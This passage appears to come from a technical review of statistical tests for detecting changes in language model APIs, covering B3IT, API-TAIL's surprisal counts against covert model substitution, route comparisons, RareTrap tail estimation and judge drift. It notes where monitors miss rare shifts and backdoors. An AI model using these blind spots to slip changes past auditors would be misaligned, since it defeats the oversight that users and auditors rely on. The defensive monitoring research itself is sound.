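The translation experiment set δ to 0.0072, the distance produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. It compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, which had average BLEU scores (a measure of overlap with reference translations) of 0.168 and 0.297 respectively. The test detected the difference between the models in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts.

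These tolerances are hard to interpret because the estimated distance kept growing as the network received more training data. The test can also miss a rare shift. If six more outputs in 1,000 become extreme, the distance is less than 0.006, which is within the translation tolerance. With δ = 0.0038, the best possible bet would raise the stake by about 0.25% per prompt, but dividing by e^δ would lower it by 0.38%, so the test would usually miss the shift even if its distance exceeded the tolerance. The proof that the test eventually detects every change larger than the tolerance assumes that the network finds a profitable bet, but no such bet exists in this case.

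With δ = 0, the best bet would need roughly 1,300 prompts on average. The network would also have to learn that bet from a handful of extreme outputs, so the real delay would be longer. Richter and colleagues note that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors, which make a model misbehave only on special inputs.

### Prompts with tied first tokens

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for any change in a model without scoring its answers. At temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness, a model should always choose its most likely token. For some prompts, though, two or more tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny numerical differences between runs make the first token alternate. A small change to the model's weights usually breaks the tie.

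The method, called B3IT, works as follows:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep those that give more than one first token.
2. Collect 50 first tokens for each of five such prompts.
3. At each later check, collect three more for each prompt and compare them with the original 50.

The simplest version raises an alarm if a token appears in one sample but not in the other. If k tokens are tied and equally likely, the probability of a false alarm from samples of n₁ and n₂ is at most

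k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

With two tied tokens and three later samples, this is 25% for a single prompt, the chance that all three samples show the same token. With six later samples, it would be about 3%. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead averaged the difference in token frequencies over the five prompts.

B3IT and Model Equality Testing were compared on nine open models altered by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise. Accuracy was reported as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. B3IT reached 0.90 for about $2.20 a year with hourly checks. At that cost, Model Equality Testing reached only 0.61, and it needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

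An area under the ROC curve of 0.90 is less impressive for a monitor that needs few false alarms. If the test statistic were normally distributed with the same variance whether or not the outputs had shifted, this area would correspond to a power of about 57% at a 5% false-alarm rate and 10% at a 0.1% rate.

In a field trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and detected eight persistent changes. In one case, the provider's public changelog confirmed that requests for a Mistral model were going to a different model. It is not known whether most of the other changes were real, so the trial's false-alarm rate cannot be calculated.

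B3IT is a very cheap form of prompt replay, suited to detecting changes that affect every request. If a routing error affected 0.8% of requests, as one did at Anthropic, the 15 daily samples would include a misrouted request on only about 11% of days. An alarm also doesn't indicate whether the answers have become worse.

### Counting atypical answers

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, study a problem much closer to a rare shift, in which a dishonest provider answers a small fraction of requests with a cheaper model and the rest with the advertised one. The auditor sees only text but can run the advertised model to score it.

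The score is based on surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the advertised model gives to a token. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three possible next tokens. Their surprisals are 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30. The average of these, weighted by probability, is the entropy, 0.80. The excess surprisal is a token's surprisal minus the entropy, so it is −0.45 for the likeliest token and +1.50 for the least likely.

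If the advertised model wrote the text, the excess surprisal averages zero at every position, whatever came before. The excesses are therefore uncorrelated even though the tokens depend on one another, and their variances can simply be added. The score for a whole answer is

z = (sum of the excess surprisals) / √(sum of their variances)

For long answers, z should roughly follow a standard normal distribution. If every position had the probabilities above, a 30-token answer would reach z = 3 with a total excess of about 11.5, and one token with a probability of one in a million would be enough to produce that. A 400-token answer would need a total excess of about 42, so it would have to contain several unusual tokens.

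Honest providers use different temperatures, penalties for repeated words and hidden instructions, and all of these change z. The audit allows for them as follows:

1. Find the temperature at which the z scores of the whole batch add up to nearly zero, and use the scores at that temperature.
2. Count the answers with z above 3.
3. Simulate the same count for honest answers under each of 16 to 19 permitted configurations, and find the 95th percentile for each.
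4. Raise an alarm if the actual count is above the largest of these percentiles.

Mei and colleagues tested the method on 26 honest commercial endpoints, with 4,000 simulated audits of 200 requests for each. The audits reused answers to the same 1,000 prompts, so they overlap heavily. To measure power, the researchers mixed real answers from a substitute model with locally generated answers from the advertised one. The substitutes in the table are the previous Qwen release, from an outside provider, and a smaller Gemma model:

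| Advertised model, answer length | Answers above 3 needed for an alarm | Highest false-alarm rate | Power, 5% replaced | Power, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 30 tokens | 8 | 3.5% | 9% | 33% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 400 tokens | 6 | 0.2% | 19% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-31B, up to 30 tokens | 9 | 0.3% | 29% | 89% |
| Gemma-4-31B, up to 400 tokens | 6 | 6.9% | 95% | 100% |

Across all substitutes, power at 10% replacement was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. One endpoint slightly exceeded the 5% used in calibration, but all endpoints stayed below the 10% limit that Mei and colleagues set for real providers.

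They also ran Model Equality Testing and a rank-based test on the short answers, calibrated over the same configurations. The rank-based test compares each answer with 100 local answers to the same prompt, as in the design by Säilynoja and colleagues. Neither test detected a 10% replacement in a meaningful share of audits. This is expected because both tests average over the whole distribution, but the comparison used the researchers' own adaptations of both tests and favored the method they had developed.

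Fitting the temperature greatly affects the test's power. With a fixed temperature, the threshold had to cover every permitted temperature at once, and power fell to zero in three of the four settings. But fitting also hides a little of the evidence of a shift, because the fitted temperature changes with the outputs. Replacing 10% of the short Qwen answers moved the average fitted temperature from 0.50 to 0.57.

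The test almost always missed the previous Qwen release when it was served from its developer's own platform. Power on long answers was at most 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them replaced. When an outside provider served the same release, power was 69% with 200 requests and 10% replaced. The platform's settings may favour likely tokens, which could explain the difference. The count considers only text that is more surprising than expected, so it would miss unusually predictable text.

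### The cost of permitting many configurations

An alarm shows only that the answers fit none of the permitted configurations. When Mei and colleagues removed the five configurations with repetition penalties, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 27% on short answers. An endpoint that openly adds its own instructions to every prompt triggered alarms in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

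The permitted variation also limits how small a change the audit can detect. If z were exactly normal, 200 honest answers would include an average of 0.27 with z above 3, and two such answers would be enough for an alarm at the 5% level. The audit requires six to nine, partly because z is not exactly normal, especially for short answers, and partly because the least favourable configuration sets the threshold.

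If the counts are close to Poisson, these thresholds imply that the least favourable configurations produce scores above 3 in roughly 1% to 2% of answers. For an endpoint that normally produces almost no such answers, six more per 1,000 would still be below the permitted rate, so the audit would miss the change however many requests the auditor sent. A team that monitors its own model can avoid most of this loss of sensitivity by recording the exact configuration and testing against only that configuration.

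### One threshold or many

API-TAIL's count resembles higher criticism restricted to a single cut-off, and Mei and colleagues cite Donoho and Jin's 2004 paper for the idea of testing for an excess of large scores. Fixing the cut-off avoids the loss of power from searching over cut-offs, and a single answer with an extreme score adds only one to the count.

The disadvantage is that 3 may be the wrong place to look. Suppose that honest scores are exactly standard normal and the auditor has 200 answers. These are the approximate powers at the 5% level for two kinds of change:

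| Change | Cut-off at 3 | Cut-off at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 answers rise by 1.5 standard deviations | 47% | 73% |
| 2 answers rise by 5 standard deviations | 97% | 11% |

A test that scanned all cut-offs could detect both changes, though with somewhat less power than the better choice in each row. The count also ignores how extreme each answer is. Under API-TAIL's thresholds, three answers with z = 20 would not raise an alarm, even if no permitted configuration ever produced such an answer.

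None of the five studies from 2025 and 2026 in this section applies higher criticism or a test with equal local levels to the scores of a deployed language model. Applying either seems mathematically feasible. The auditor could compute the smallest local p-value for each simulated honest audit, find its critical value under each configuration, and use the strictest of these values. Equal local levels would probably suit this procedure better than higher criticism, because the critical value for higher criticism would depend mainly on the most extreme answer from the least favourable configuration.

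### Whole runs as observations

Wu and colleagues also use excess surprisal, but they compare long runs instead of counting short answers. They tested seven routes to the same DeepSeek model, meaning seven services that claimed to provide it, including the developer's own. For each route they collected 20 runs of 500 tokens and calculated

D = |average excess surprisal over the 500 tokens|

They treat these as 20 observations per route, not 10,000, and resample whole runs to compute confidence intervals, for the same reason that a group permutation test shuffles whole conversations.

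They keep every value of D and report the upper tail as well as the median, because a route that is usually faithful may occasionally be far off:

| Route | Median D | 95th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own | 0.0055 | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| StreamLake | 0.0041 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| DigitalOcean | 0.0088 | 0.054 | 0.060 |

StreamLake has the lowest median of all seven routes but the second-highest maximum, which a comparison of medians would not reveal. Wu and colleagues set no alarm threshold for D and report no false-alarm rate or power. They call the tail results descriptive.

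Twenty runs are too few to establish a difference in the tail. At least two DigitalOcean runs exceeded the developer's maximum, but with two samples of 20, five would be needed for a one-sided p-value below 0.05. DigitalOcean had the largest D of the seven routes in 5 of the 20 rounds. If all the routes were identical, a given route would have the largest D in at least 5 rounds about 15% of the time.

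D has two further weaknesses as a monitoring score. Averaging over 500 tokens dilutes a short burst of strange text. A changed model can also be less random than the reference, which lowers the average surprisal and may cancel the rise caused by unusual word choices.

A separate part of *Ventor-QTest* reports a formal test. Wu and colleagues sent each route 12 fixed prompts 50 times each, asking for a random choice among a few digits, and compared the answer frequencies with the reference model's probabilities. At an overall 5% level, the test rejected a match with the reference model for all six third-party routes, with corrected p-values of 0.00035, but not for the developer's own route (p = 0.52). By their planning formula, 600 answers give 90% power to detect an average divergence of 0.031, and the smallest third-party estimate was 0.12. However, one unchanged route is too few to estimate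 the false-alarm rate well, and the calculation treats repeated requests as independent.

The tail results may matter for long tasks, but the evidence is weak. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, DigitalOcean's success rate fell from 83% on the shortest quarter of tasks to 14% on the longest. The average for five other routes also fell, from 77% to 28%. Of DigitalOcean's 56 failures, 47 were timeouts, which slow servers could explain. The benchmark and the runs also took place at different times.

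### Estimating a rare rate is a different task

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates how often a model does something extreme, such as writing an answer of 20,000 tokens or more. Its method, RareTrap, first defines an artificial distribution of prompts. For each prompt, it draws 200 random numbers, maps them to 40 points in the token space of a second model, the surrogate, and replaces each point with the nearest token. The resulting string need not make sense.

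The method then reaches rare behaviour in stages:

1. Run 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the most extreme answers.
2. Make small changes to those prompts to produce 900 new ones, keeping only changes whose answers are at least as extreme as the cut-off from the previous stage.
3. Repeat until at least a tenth of the answers reach the target, then multiply the fractions from all the stages.

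With Qwen3-14B as its own surrogate, the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331, or about 3.3 in 1,000, from 2,800 prompts. Sampling 2,800 prompts directly would produce about nine such answers, with a relative error of 33%. The staged method could reduce this to about 14% if the prompts within each stage were independent, but they are not, so the true error is larger. Eshra and colleagues checked four estimates against direct sampling, and all four agreed.

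The estimate applies only to the artificial prompts. Some results differed by up to two orders of magnitude depending on the surrogate. For one Nemotron model, the estimated rate of very long answers was 54.5% with one surrogate and 0.9% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading these figures as rates in actual use.

Detecting a change in a rate requires less accurate measurement than estimating the rate, because a constant bias affects both sides of the comparison. A toxicity classifier that misses half of all toxic answers gives a poor estimate of how common they are, but it can still show that they have become seven times as frequent. A good estimate from before release does not reveal later changes in the rate. A team could run RareTrap again after each update with the same surrogate and mapping, but this would detect only changes in how the model answers artificial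 prompts. Detecting changes confined to real conversations requires a test on scores from real use.

### When the judge changes

A judge model's bias is harmless only while it stays constant. Suppose a judge gives the worst score, 10, to 10 of 10,000 reference outputs and, after an update to the judge, to 7 of 1,000 deployed outputs. The permutation p-value is 0.0004, but the scores alone cannot show whether the monitored model's answers got worse or the judge became stricter.

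The team can find out by having the current judge rescore the 10,000 stored reference outputs, much as Li's method rescores a fixed set of labelled items:

| Reference outputs rated 10 after rescoring | p-value for the 7 deployed outputs | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0004 | The judge's change does not explain the alarm |
| 30 | about 0.05 | The judge explains part of the rise, and the rest may be chance |
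| 70 | about 0.5 | The judge explains the whole rise |

Rescoring also makes the test valid again, because the same judge has now rated both samples. This works even if the old judge is no longer available, as long as the team stored the outputs and not just their scores. The team should rescore some outputs at regular intervals, and all of them before acting on an alarm.

Rescoring only the outputs that originally received a 10 would be misleading, though it would take less compute. If ratings vary from run to run, some of those outputs received a 10 by chance and will score lower the next time even if the judge is unchanged. This method would also miss every output that the new judge has raised to 10. Rescoring a random subset avoids both problems, but a small subset will contain too few extreme ratings to reveal a change in the tail. Scoring the same outputs twice with the current judge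 shows how much variation to expect from chance.

The language model studies differ in how exposed they are to changes in the models they use to evaluate outputs. Richter and colleagues' procedure scores the original and current answers together, so an update to the toxicity classifier affects both sets of scores. Mei and colleagues run the scoring model on their own hardware with settings that give identical results every time. Wu and colleagues depend on a hosted reference model and acknowledge that their p-values do not account for changes in it.

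Rescoring the reference sample can still miss a change in the judge that affects only new kinds of output. For example, a judge might become stricter about a style of answer that the monitored model adopted after release and that the reference sample lacks. The old outputs would keep their ratings, so the judge's change would look like a decline in the model. The team can check for this by having people rate a few recent high-scoring outputs, or by rescoring those outputs with the old judge if a copy is available.
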